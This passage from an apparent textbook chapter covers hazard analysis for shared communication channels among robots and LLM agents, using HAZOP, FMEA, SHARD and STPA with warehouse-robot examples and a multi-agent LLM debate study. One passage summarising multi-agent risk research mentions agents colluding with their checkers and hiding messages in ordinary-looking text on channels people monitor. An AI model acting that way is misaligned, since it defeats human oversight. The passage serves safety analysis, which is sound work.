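A channel can also fail because too many correct messages arrive at once. Suppose a help desk has five operators who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 600 requests an hour. The desk serves 800 vehicles, each of which normally asks for help about once every two hours, so about 400 requests arrive per hour and the operators are busy two-thirds of the time.

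If traffic lights fail across the city and every vehicle sends the operator desk a request once every ten minutes, 4,800 requests arrive per hour. The desk can answer only 600 an hour, so the queue grows by 4,200 an hour. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait 70 minutes for an answer. The desk would need 40 operators to keep up. In much the same way, Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco sent confirmation requests faster than its staff could answer them.

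A queue of 4,200 requests from 800 vehicles can only form if waiting vehicles send repeat requests, which may well happen if the software resends unanswered ones. Unless the desk deletes the old copies, the operators will spend time on vehicles that have already left. Even if the lights come back after an hour, the usual 400 requests an hour keep arriving, so the leftover queue shrinks by only 200 an hour and takes another 21 hours to clear.

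With better software, each vehicle would send one request and wait. The queue could then never exceed 800, but traffic would hardly improve. The operators release 600 vehicles an hour, and each drives for ten minutes before it needs help again, so about 100 are moving at any time and 700 are standing still. Doubling the staff would raise the number of moving vehicles to about 200.

No test of one vehicle would reveal this, because a single vehicle always gets its answer in 30 seconds. A hazard analysis should identify the request rate at which demand exceeds capacity, here one request per vehicle every 80 minutes, and any event that could push the whole fleet past it. Letting one answer serve several vehicles can also help. If the 800 vehicles are waiting at 100 junctions and an operator can clear each junction with one answer, the five operators need ten minutes, but a mistaken answer then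 sends eight vehicles into a junction instead of one.

### Why two agents cannot be certain that they agree

Some tasks require two agents to act together or not at all. Computer scientists illustrate this difficulty with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills can take a city only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement but does not know whether it arrived. If the first general acknowledges that message in turn, he does not know whether his reply arrived.

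No finite number of messages can guarantee that the generals attack together. Suppose some exchange did work, and take the shortest one. The sender of its last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so has to attack either way. The receiver must then also attack either way, or the plan could fail. The generals could therefore leave out the last message, and the shorter exchange would still work. That contradicts the choice of the shortest one, unless the generals can manage with no messages at all. They lack common knowledge, in which each knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds one level.

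In the warehouse, the twelve robots might have to reverse the direction of a one-way aisle. If eleven switch and one doesn't, that one will meet the others head-on. On a radio channel that loses one message in ten, the chance that a single "switch now" reaches all twelve is 0.9¹², or 28%. Sending every robot three copies raises the chance to almost 99% if each copy is lost independently, but interference that lasts a few seconds may wipe out all the copies together.

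Practical protocols are designed to make uncertainty harmless rather than eliminate it. The reservation service could grant each slot at a crossing only until a stated time. If the grant gets lost, the robot waits at the line. If the robot's message that it has left the crossing gets lost, the service waits for the slot to expire. Either loss causes a delay of a few seconds without putting two robots in the crossing, provided that the clocks agree and a robot that cannot clear the crossing in time does not enter. Similarly, VDA 5050 lets a disconnected robot drive only as far as the last point the controller released.

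For the one-way aisle, the controller could use a method from databases called two-phase commit. The controller first asks all twelve robots whether they are ready to switch. A robot that agrees is bound to follow the controller's decision, and the controller orders the switch only if all of them agree. But a robot that agrees and then loses contact before receiving the decision can neither switch nor carry on as before. It has to stand still, possibly across an escape route, which is hazard H3. A three-phase version removes one cause of indefinite waiting but needs another round of messages.

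An agent must usually either act on a belief about the other agents that may be false, or wait. Which is worse depends on the losses the analyst has listed. A protocol designed for bank transfers, where waiting is usually safe, may cause a robot to wait when acting would be safer.

### Agents that react to each other

Agents can swing back and forth between options when they all respond to the same report and their responses change the conditions it describes. Suppose eight warehouse robots are using the north aisle and four the south, and a shared traffic report comes out once a minute. Each robot takes the aisle that the report shows is emptier. After the first report all twelve are in the south aisle, and after the next all twelve are in the north. Each report was accurate, and any one robot would have chosen well if it had been the only one to act on it.

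It helps if the robots do not all react at once. If each of the eight robots in the busier aisle switches with a probability of one in four, two will move on average, leaving six in each aisle.

LLM agents have a feedback loop of this kind when they discuss a problem, since each reads the others' answers and revises its own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how such discussions go wrong. Teams of typically three, five or seven agents worked on tasks from eight datasets, including medical questions, finance and programming. In most of the non-coding tasks, the agents answered alone in the first round, then saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise for up to four more rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built their taxonomy of failures from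 the 3,211 wrong runs that lasted more than one round. Language models labelled these runs, and people checked a sample.

A run could have several labels. Some of the most common were:

| Failure | Share of the 3,211 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Any failure to recover from an error or disagreement | 94.9% |
| Any failure in reaching consensus | 83.4% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 62.1% |
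| Premature consensus: agreeing without checking | 59.6% |
| Oscillating consensus: switching or splitting between answers | 26.0% |

These figures are shares of failures, so they do not measure how likely a discussion is to fail. The first figure is also less striking than it looks, because a discussion that lasts several rounds and still ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

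Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful runs to find out which errors distinguish failures, and 91.2% of these runs contained at least one error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in the successful runs and comparable failed ones, at 35%. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful runs and 71% of the failed ones, and oscillation in 14% and 29%. The researchers conclude that successful and failed runs differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

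Those gaps may be overstated, because the model that labelled the failed runs knew they had failed, while the model that labelled the successful runs did not know the outcome. For a separate experiment on early warnings, the same researchers collected 152 pairs of discussions, each pair on the same question, with one right and one wrong result. A model that was not told the results found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 discussions, split almost evenly between right and wrong. This experiment defined premature consensus somewhat more strictly, but the result suggests that hindsight or harder questions account for part of the original gaps. Quick agreement is also often a good sign, since groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time.

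Overall, discussion corrected more errors than it caused. On the six datasets without programming tasks, 20.7% of discussions began with a wrong majority and ended with the right answer, while 3.6% went from right to wrong. Another 40.6% began wrong and stayed wrong. On ethical judgements, however, 12.3% changed from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right.

Groups of three agents overrode a correct minority answer in 11.4% of discussions, and groups of seven did so in 17.7%. Increasing the group size from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures.

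The agents' stated confidence behaved rather like the computed variance of robots A and B. It rose by 10.5 points between the first and last rounds in runs that ended wrong, compared with 5.5 points in runs that ended right. The wrong runs had more room to rise because they started at about 79, while the correct runs started at about 88. But the wrong runs finished at 89, close to the correct runs' 93, so confidence is a poor way to decide which agent to trust or when to stop.

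The study's debating agents ran on open models, some of them quite small, and exchanged arguments in orderly rounds. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully cover agents that interact mainly through files, memory or tools, as many working LLM agents do. An analyst can use the study's labels as a guide to what to look for in such a system but should not assume the percentages apply there.

Information from outside the group reduced failures most. On two datasets of questions that require several facts, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate.

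## How can a shared channel be searched for failure modes, signal by signal?

An analyst with a new fleet needs a routine for finding faults in the design. Faults such as double counting, old positions and overloaded help desks are easy to recognise once someone has described them, but the routine should also find faults that nobody has described yet. In the oldest routines, the analyst goes through a system item by item and considers how each item could go wrong.

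### HAZOP and FMEA

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Engineers developed it in the 1970s, as Guiochet (2016) notes in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*. A team goes through the drawing of a plant one pipe at a time. It lists the properties that matter in each pipe, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and combines each with the guide words "none", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than" and "reverse". "More" and "temperature" together suggest a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team then looks for its causes and consequences.

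*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) gives the example of a pipe that carries hydrocarbon from storage to a reactor. The team combines "none" with "flow" and considers what happens if nothing arrives because the storage is empty or the pump has failed. The reactor then loses its feed, and polymer forms in a heat exchanger. The team asks for a low-level alarm on a tank along the way, then considers "more flow". If a deviation is harmless or has no plausible cause, the team records why. It analyses start-up, shutdown and maintenance in the same way as normal running.

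In a trial that Pumfrey led on an aircraft system, the team consisted of a leader, a recorder, a designer, a member of the independent testing group and a users' representative. They met in three-hour sessions. The leader turned out to matter a lot, because the designer was reserved and the users' representative was rather bullish.

FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) is usually traced to American military procedures of the late 1940s. Analysts define the system, list each component's known failure modes, work out their effects, consider how to detect or limit those effects, and make recommendations. In Pumfrey's example, a car's speed sensor stops giving a signal. The car's computer then calculates a speed of zero, and the automatic gearbox may select so low a gear that the wheels lock. FMEA has no standard team or worksheet, and Pumfrey cites a bibliography with around 50 different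 procedures and standards for it.

### SHARD: guide words for information

A message has no pressure or temperature, so the chemical guide words fit it poorly. Pumfrey, at the University of York, adapted HAZOP to the information that flows between parts of a computer system and called the result Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). It has five guide words:

- omission: an expected message does not arrive
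- commission: a message arrives that nobody should have sent
- early
- late
- wrong value: the message arrives on time, but its content is wrong

Pumfrey had started with a more elaborate table of guide words, tailored to each type of data and each way of sending it. The aircraft team argued about the table, kept revising it, and afterwards said they would have preferred a few general words. They covered only seven flows in two days, but they confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had not described.

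SHARD analysts start with the system's outputs and work backwards, because a computer can only do harm through its outputs. If an output has no dangerous failure modes, the flows that lead only to that output need little attention. For each flow, the analysts write down what it should do, apply the guide words, and record the causes and effects of each possible failure, along with any means of detecting it or protecting against it. They then either justify the design or recommend a change.

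Searching a channel signal by signal takes time. For a computer-assisted braking system, two researchers spent about 300 hours on 73 deviations in nine flows, and did much of the work at least twice because the design kept changing. When one of them worked alone, that person made clearly less progress per hour, partly from running out of ideas.

Pumfrey's case most like a group of agents is a pair of missile launchers at opposite ends of a frigate. Their controllers exchanged messages so that the launchers would never fire at the same time, because the missiles' paths could cross above the ship. If the direct link failed, the controllers could communicate through other systems. The first day's meeting soon identified the backup link and the way the controllers switched to it as particular concerns. The company's engineers had already reached the same view.

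### Two messages in the warehouse

The same five words apply to the twelve warehouse robots. Suppose the camera service sends each robot its position ten times a second, and a robot stops if it receives nothing for a full second.

| Guide word | Deviation and possible cause | Effect on one robot | Effect on all twelve | Detection and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No position arrives; the camera service has crashed | It stops, and the others drive around it | All stop where they are, perhaps across the escape route (H3) | The robot notices within a second; it could use its wheel sensors to reach a clear bay |
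| Commission | Old positions arrive again; the service restarts and resends them | It briefly steers for the wrong place | All swerve at once, and none follows the path it has broadcast (H1) | Sequence numbers, so that robots ignore repeats |
| Early | Positions refer to a new map before the robot has loaded it | It misjudges where the aisle is (H1) | During the update, robots disagree about where the aisles are (H1, H2) | A map version in every message |
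| Late | Positions are half a second old; image processing is overloaded | At 1.5 metres per second, it stops 75 cm too far forward (H2) | The same can happen at every crossing (H2) | A timestamp, but a robot that rejects late positions soon has none |
| Wrong value | Positions are 40 cm off; a camera has tilted | It passes 40 cm closer to people (H1) | All robots under that camera shift together (H1) | Floor markers that each robot reads for itself |

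The other message is a reservation grant, such as "robot 7 may use crossing 4 until 10:15:20". A robot gives its slot back when its position shows that it has left the crossing.

| Guide word | Deviation and possible cause | Effect on one robot | Effect on all twelve | Detection and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No grant arrives; there is radio interference | It waits at the line | Queues form at every crossing, perhaps across the escape route (H3) | A timeout; waiting lines well away from the escape route |
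| Commission | The service grants a slot that another robot holds; it has restarted and lost its records | It enters an occupied crossing (H2) | This can happen at every crossing just after the restart (H2) | After a restart, the service waits until all old grants have run out |
| Early | The grant begins before the last robot is out; that robot's position was 40 cm too far forward | It meets the back of the other robot (H2) | The same happens wherever robots travel in the direction of the shift (H2) | The stop sensor; a short gap between slots |
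| Late | Most of the slot has passed when the grant arrives; the service is overloaded | It has too little time to cross and asks again | All ask again, which adds to the overload (H3) | The robot checks the end time; a limit on repeat requests |
| Wrong value | The grant is for the wrong crossing; the robot's old map has numbers 4 and 5 the other way round | It enters a crossing that another robot holds (H2) | None, if all twelve have the same old map | A map version in every request |

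The column for all twelve robots changes the analysis in several places. For example, the tilted camera is harder to detect when robots share it. A robot that measures 3 metres to its neighbour could notice an error if the service's positions put them 2.6 metres apart. But if both positions have shifted by the same amount, the distance between them is still correct, so this check misses the error.

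The swapped crossing numbers, by contrast, are dangerous when some robots have the corrected map and others don't. If all twelve robots call crossing 4 "crossing 5", they still take turns, because the reservation service only compares numbers. An operator who cautiously tries the corrected map on one robot first would create the dangerous mixture.

Standard worksheets have no such column, mainly because they follow one flow from its source to one destination. SHARD analysts record only the effect at the immediate destination and leave wider effects to the rows for later flows. With twelve destinations, they could write twelve rows that all end in "the robot stops and the others drive around it". Each row would be correct if the other eleven robots were working, but not if all twelve stopped at once. FMEA sheets often have a column for effects on the whole system, where a careful analyst could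 describe the stopped fleet, but a row about one robot's broken receiver gives the analyst no reason to do so.

Pumfrey's discarded table is useful here because one of its ways of sending data was a "pool", which one program writes to and many can read. If the writer stops, the readers keep reading the last value, as they would with a telemetry store. The table's prompt for a late message in a pool was therefore "old data".

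### Ranking the rows

Many FMEA sheets end with a risk priority number, which is supposed to show what to fix first. Analysts rank severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ranks, so the result lies between 1 and 1,000.

Critics object that ranks only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but it needn't be twice as bad, so it is unclear what the product measures. Suppose the analysts rank the tilted camera 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for detection, which gives 90. They rank a flat battery in one robot 3, 8 and 4, which gives 96. The team would then deal with flat batteries before the tilted camera, which could cause a robot to drive into a person. The scale is also coarser than it looks, since only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products.

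When agents share a channel, analysts also have to decide which agents to consider when ranking severity. A missing position might score 2 for severity if it stops one robot and 9 if it stops the fleet. With 4 for likelihood and 2 for detection, the product of the three ranks is 16 for the robot and 72 for the fleet. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced this product in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that assigns each combination of ranks a high, medium or low priority and gives severity the most weight.

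### HAZOP for robots that work with people

Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, takes its list of items from diagrams that software developers draw anyway, in a standard set called the Unified Modeling Language (UML). One type of diagram shows which messages pass between a robot and a person, and in what order. A message can be physical, such as a patient pulling on a handle. The analyst applies guide words to each message's order, timing, sender and receiver, conditions and content, and also to the conditions for starting and finishing a task. For instance, a robotic walker should help a patient stand up only if its battery has enough charge. Applying "no" to that condition, the analyst finds that the walker could start without enough charge and stop halfway, causing the patient to fall.

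Three research projects used the method. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI developed mobile factory robots with arms, and MIRAS developed the walker.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations considered | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations the analyst interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Interpreted deviations that led to a recommendation | 274 | 85 | 36 |
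| Hazards found in the whole study | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, plus reviews by colleagues and experts. For the walker, the researchers had also held an ordinary hazard workshop. The workshop found only six of the sixteen hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all six. This is encouraging, but the laboratory that invented the method ran the comparison, and a workshop takes much less work than going through hundreds of deviations.

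The results also seem to depend heavily on the analyst. Each project had a different one, and the share of message deviations they found worth interpreting fell from 42% in PHRIENDS to 4% in SAPHARI, although Guiochet considers the projects about equally complex. Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, likewise argues from a questionnaire that the quality of a HAZOP depends on the participants' experience and expertise. He proposes giving the team simulation results to make up for gaps in their knowledge.

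Some of Guiochet's guide words cover messages that go to the wrong recipient, or to more or fewer recipients than intended. SHARD's five words have no direct equivalent, and an analyst of shared channels should probably add one. For example, a notice that an aisle is closed may be correct and on time but reach only nine of the twelve robots. The PHRIENDS project had one robot and one person, so it did not use the recipient guide words. Guiochet kept them in the list and expects them to be useful for robots that communicate with other robots.

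### A swarm held back by a robot that keeps signalling

A partly broken robot can do more harm than one that has failed completely. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) reports this result from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a swarm, a large group of simple robots without a leader. The robots had to stay together, find a beacon and surround it. Each regularly broadcast "I am here" over short-range radio and turned back if it was losing touch with the others.

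Winfield and Nembrini checked how six faults in a robot would affect five tasks the swarm had to do. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. In all six serious cases, a motor fault or, in the worst case, a control fault left a robot unable to travel but still able to transmit. Its neighbours treated it as a member of the group and stayed close, so it anchored the swarm. A robot that lost all power stopped transmitting, and the others avoided it like any other obstacle.

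Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small robots that kept together by means of infrared flashes. They measured how long the swarm took to leave failed robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline: a failed robot that does not slow the swarm | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
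| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors that still flashes | 879 seconds |
| Two such robots | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

A single dead robot made little difference compared with the variation between runs. When a faulty robot could still flash, the time more than doubled, and a healthy robot sometimes stayed behind with it.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. The width of a swarm of N robots is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N, so the time it takes to get clear is proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. Forty robots would need 59 minutes. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, and the swarm can cope with one failed robot in ten, there is only about an even chance that forty robots get clear before too many others fail. Adding robots therefore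 makes this swarm less reliable. They acknowledge that the estimate extrapolates a long way from results with ten robots.

In the warehouse, a robot whose motor fails might keep broadcasting its intended path, and the others would keep giving way to it. SHARD classifies this as commission, because the message should have stopped. A robot could compare its broadcast path with its wheel movement and withdraw the path if the two disagree. For swarms, both papers suggest that robots should learn to recognise and isolate partly failed neighbours, rather like an immune system. O’Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, also considers active fault tolerance essential for swarms meant to work alone for long periods.

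The 2005 analysis contains little about shared channels. It covers faults in one robot or a few, up to about 5% of the swarm, and leaves radio noise to a separate study. The robots all used the same kind of radio link and ran the same control program, so interference or a programming error could affect every one of them, although Winfield and Nembrini argue that a swarm has no common point of failure because it has no central component.

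### Published lists as prompts for LLM agents

Guide words are less helpful for messages written in ordinary language. "Wrong value" suits a coordinate, but a paragraph of instructions can be wrong in many ways. Two of the older HAZOP guide words may be worth bringing back for these messages. "Part of" could describe a summary that leaves out a condition, and "as well as" could describe a message into which an outsider has slipped an extra instruction.

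Analysts can also use published lists of what tends to go wrong. Designers of robot swarms have *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, which proposes ten questions to answer before deployment. For LLM agents within one organisation, Reid and colleagues (2025), of Australia's Gradient Institute, list six failure modes. Suppose several maintenance agents read one telemetry store and add jobs to one task queue. Each failure mode then suggests a question:

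| Failure mode | Question for the maintenance agents |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | If one agent misreads a temperature and orders a restart, which others build on that restart? |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Can a job description lose a condition such as "only after the backup"? |
| Monoculture collapse | Do the agents run on similar models, so that one odd log entry could mislead them all? |
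| Conformity bias | Does a checking agent see the first agent's conclusion before it reaches its own? |
| Deficient theory of mind | Could an agent act as if the others had read a warning that only it received? |
| Mixed motive dynamics | If one agent's goal is to keep servers running and another's is to save power, do they undo each other's work? |

The list concentrates on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and leaves out agents that belong to different organisations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope and sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a common goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between an agent and the agent that is supposed to check its work. Colluding agents might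 hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text on a channel that people monitor.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to such failures:

- information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't
- network effects: errors spread from agent to agent, or similar agents fail together
- selection pressures: training or competition favours unwanted behaviour
- destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other in feedback loops, as the robots did when they all kept switching aisles
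- commitment and trust: agents cannot make promises that others can rely on
- emergent agency: a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security: attackers gain new openings

These factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. Both lists are much broader than guide words. An analyst can use them as a reminder to ask about similar models, but still has to go through the channels one by one to find out which agents read what.

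### What if every item works?

The main objection to all these methods is that harm can arise even when every component works as designed. This objection applies most strongly to FMEA, which starts from known component failures. Pumfrey reports Leveson's view that FMEA is a reliability analysis and doesn't belong in safety work, and he considers that view reasonable for some versions of FMEA.

Defenders of HAZOP and SHARD reply that the methods' guide words apply to interactions as well as components, so a deviation need not involve a broken part. In the walker project, analysts using HAZOP-UML examined how people would use the robot and found that it could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, a hazard the workshop had missed. On the frigate, Pumfrey found that analysts could describe any corrupted exchange between the launchers as a combination of missing and extra messages.

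The reply is partly right, but someone still has to think of the relevant deviation. When stop sensors that are working correctly block the warehouse's escape route after a fire alarm, no message is missing, late or wrong. The guide word "other than", which HAZOP teams also use for anything outside normal operation, might or might not lead someone to ask about fire alarms.

There are also too many combinations to check this way. Twenty kinds of message and five guide words give 100 deviations, which would take 400 hours at the braking study's rate of about four hours each. Those deviations form 4,950 pairs, which would take about 20,000 hours, or more than ten years for one person. A practised team would be faster, because the braking study included a lot of repeated work, but analysts would still have to choose which combinations to examine. In STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook,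 they choose by starting from commands and the situations in which those commands become dangerous, whether or not anything has failed.

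## How are hazards found when every component works as designed?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) attributes accidents to inadequate control, whereas FMEA traces them to a part that fails. People, machines and organisations issue commands meant to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when those commands let it go outside them. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing measurement or two conflicting commands. STPA builds on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s.

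Leveson and Thomas illustrate the idea with a 2012 accident in Moscow in which it is hard to name a part that failed. A Tupolev aircraft landed so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not open. The pilots expected them to open as usual and ran the engines up to high power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

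STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards.
2. Draw the control structure: who commands what, and what each controller learns in return.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, the commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain how those commands could come about or how good commands could go wrong on the way.

After identifying the warehouse's losses and hazards, the analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, so H2 becomes "two robots must never be in one crossing at the same time". Leveson and Thomas also add constraints for when prevention fails. If two robots do end up in one crossing, the system must detect this and get one of them out.

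### Who controls what in the warehouse

A control structure arranges controllers by authority, with the highest at the top. Suppose the warehouse also has a shift supervisor who can halt the fleet.

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | The whole fleet | Start, halt | A status display and the fire alarm |
| Reservation service | The use of crossings | Grant slot | Robots' requests, and their messages that they have left a crossing |
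| Each robot | Its own wheels | Drive, steer, brake | Its position from the ceiling cameras, the other robots' broadcast paths, its stop sensor |

Command arrows point down the diagram, and feedback arrows point up. Arrows between equals, such as the broadcast paths, run sideways. An arrow means only that the design provides a way to send something; the message may not arrive, and the receiver may not obey it.

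According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram can be enough to make a flaw obvious. Here, the reservation service controls entry to crossings but receives no information about the fire alarm. It also receives no information from the cameras, so it depends on the robots to report when a crossing is free.

### Process models, and how one channel corrupts many

A controller chooses its commands using a process model, its internal picture of what it controls and of the surroundings. In a person, this is usually called a mental model. In the Moscow accident, the reverser system and the pilots both had wrong models. The system had no sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and the pilots expected the reversers to open.

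Analysts can write a controller's process model as a list of variables and their possible values. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* does this for a train door controller. The train can be stopped, moving or unknown, and the doorway can be clear, obstructed or unknown. Adding the train's position, the state of the doors and whether there is an emergency gives 324 combinations. For each one, the analyst considers whether opening the doors or leaving them shut would be dangerous. The value "unknown" matters because a controller that has lost its feedback must still either open the doors or leave them shut.

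Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a process model can become wrong:

- The controller receives incorrect information.
- It receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it.
- The information arrives late or never.
- The design does not provide the information at all.

A shared channel can corrupt the process models of many controllers at once. When a ceiling camera tilts, every robot beneath it receives a position that is 40 centimetres off. The error can also reach the reservation service, which receives no camera data. The service updates its picture of a crossing when a robot reports having left, and the robot works that out from the position the camera gives it. If the fault affects the whole camera service, one cause corrupts thirteen process models, and only the stop sensors provide independent information.

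Cars that use the same navigation data have a similar weakness. *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2024) sketches an analysis of an automated driver that navigates by satellite positioning and by Waze, an app that pools drivers' traffic reports. The causes of hazards it lists include corrupted positioning data and deliberately misleading reports. The sketch covers one vehicle, but a false report of a clear road could send every car that uses the app down the same road.

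An ordinary STPA lists a tilted camera as a cause under many commands, spread over many pages. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) covers a neural-network controller and includes a separate list of common-cause scenarios. A fleet analyst could make such a list by sorting the finished scenarios by channel.

### Unsafe ways to grant a slot

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can be unsafe. A complete entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. For "grant slot", the entries might include these:

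| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reservation service does not grant a slot when the waiting robot stands across the escape route | H3 |
| Given | It grants a slot while another robot is still in the crossing | H2 |
| Given | It grants a slot for a crossing on the escape route while people are evacuating | H1, H3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It grants a slot to the second robot in a queue before the first, which is blocking the way | H3 |
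| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It lets a slot run out while the robot is still in the crossing | H2 |

The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's model of it. For example, "while another robot is still in the crossing" is a correct context, but "when the service has wrongly recorded the crossing as empty" is a cause and belongs in the next step.

The evacuation entry differs most from what guide words tend to produce. The grant is on time and its content is correct, and the service has followed its rules. It is dangerous only because of what is happening in the building. The analyst is likely to find it because loss L2 mentions people who need the escape route, and they would most obviously need it during a fire alarm.

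Leveson and Thomas say that the four types provably cover every form an unsafe command can take. Analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, and that list is open-ended.

### A scenario in which nothing fails

In one entry, the service grants a slot while another robot is still in the crossing. For example, Robot 3 has a ten-second slot for crossing 4 and needs about three seconds to get across. When it is halfway over, a person steps in front of it and stops to read a label. The stop sensor halts the robot, as it should.

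After ten seconds, the slot expires. The reservation service has received no message that robot 3 has left, but it treats an expired slot as free and grants the next slot to robot 7. Robot 7 has robot 3's broadcast path, which puts robot 3 well past the crossing by now. So robot 7 drives in while robot 3 is still there, putting two robots in one crossing (H2).

Every part has worked as designed. The expiry rule is a sensible precaution against lost messages, and the sensor is there to make the robot stop for people. The ceiling cameras have had robot 3's correct position throughout, but they send each robot only its own position and send nothing to the reservation service. The scenario therefore arises because the design lacks the necessary feedback.

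Robot 7's own stop sensor would probably prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas would keep the entry anyway, because STPA is a worst-case method and the sensor might not work when needed. The sensor also would not prevent both robots from standing in the crossing, where they might block each other.

After a fire alarm, when robots halt for people all over the warehouse, this can happen at every crossing at about the same time.

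The obvious remedies have drawbacks. If the cameras reported to the reservation service, it could track which crossings were occupied, but a camera fault could then corrupt the grants directly. If the service waited for each robot to report that it had left, a lost message would block the crossing, which could lead to H3. Robot 3 could request more time, but only while the radio was working.

STPA also covers correct commands that are not carried out properly. For example, the supervisor might order the fleet to halt in time, but a robot with a heavy load rolls on into a crossing.

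### Several controllers, one process

The standard form of an unsafe control action names one controller and one command, which becomes awkward when several controllers act on the same process. Suppose the reservation service is down, and the robots settle by radio who crosses first. Whether it is unsafe for robot 5 to stay at the line depends on what robot 6 does. Waiting is right if robot 6 goes, but if both wait, the crossing is stuck and a queue may build up across the escape route.

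An analyst can include the other robot in the context, as in "robot 5 does not enter while robot 6 does not enter either". This is manageable with two robots, but with twelve the analyst would have to think of the relevant combinations unaided.

*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), a master's thesis at MIT, extended STPA to look for conflicts between controllers. It examined three driver assistance systems meant for the same car and found conflicts that would have prevented them from working together on the road. Later work at MIT produced two broader extensions. STPA-Coordination examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. STPA-Teaming starts from a description of how the controllers relate to each other, then searches for unsafe combinations of their actions.

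Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, set out that description. It has seven structural dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values | Warehouse without the reservation service |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Humans, machines or both | Machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises, peers, or a mixture | Peers |
| Intent | Cooperative, mixed or adversarial | Cooperative |
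| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Global, since all robots use one radio channel |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation only, or none, so that each must predict the others | Messages, plus what the stop sensors detect |
| Roles | Prescribed, changing or improvised | Prescribed, if the operator planned for this outage |
| Origin | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in use | Designed together, if one firm made them all |

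The last row matters in fleets with robots from different manufacturers, because two robots can follow the same message standard and still respond differently to the same message.

Kopeikin and colleagues then name nine dynamics, which are things that controllers in a team do or undergo. The warehouse examples here are illustrations:

- lateral coordination: robots tell each other their intended paths
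- mutually closing control loops: one robot watches the blind side of another that is reversing
- cognitive alignment: all the robots keep the same map of closed aisles
- shared authority: the supervisor and the reservation service can both hold a robot at a line
- transfer of authority: a person takes over a stuck robot by remote control
- dynamic authority: after an alarm, robots may leave a crossing without a slot
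- dynamic hierarchy: one robot directs the others while the service is down
- dynamic membership: robots leave the fleet to charge and come back
- dynamic connectivity: radio links drop out behind metal shelving

One study classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, including drone light shows and aircraft that avoid each other automatically. In this sample, systems still being designed had more complex interactions than those already in use, but the sample does not represent all systems.

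### Counting the combinations

At the crossing, each robot can enter, send the message "after you", do both or do neither. Two robots therefore have 4 × 4 = 16 possible combinations, which is the number of rows that Kopeikin and colleagues list for two controllers.

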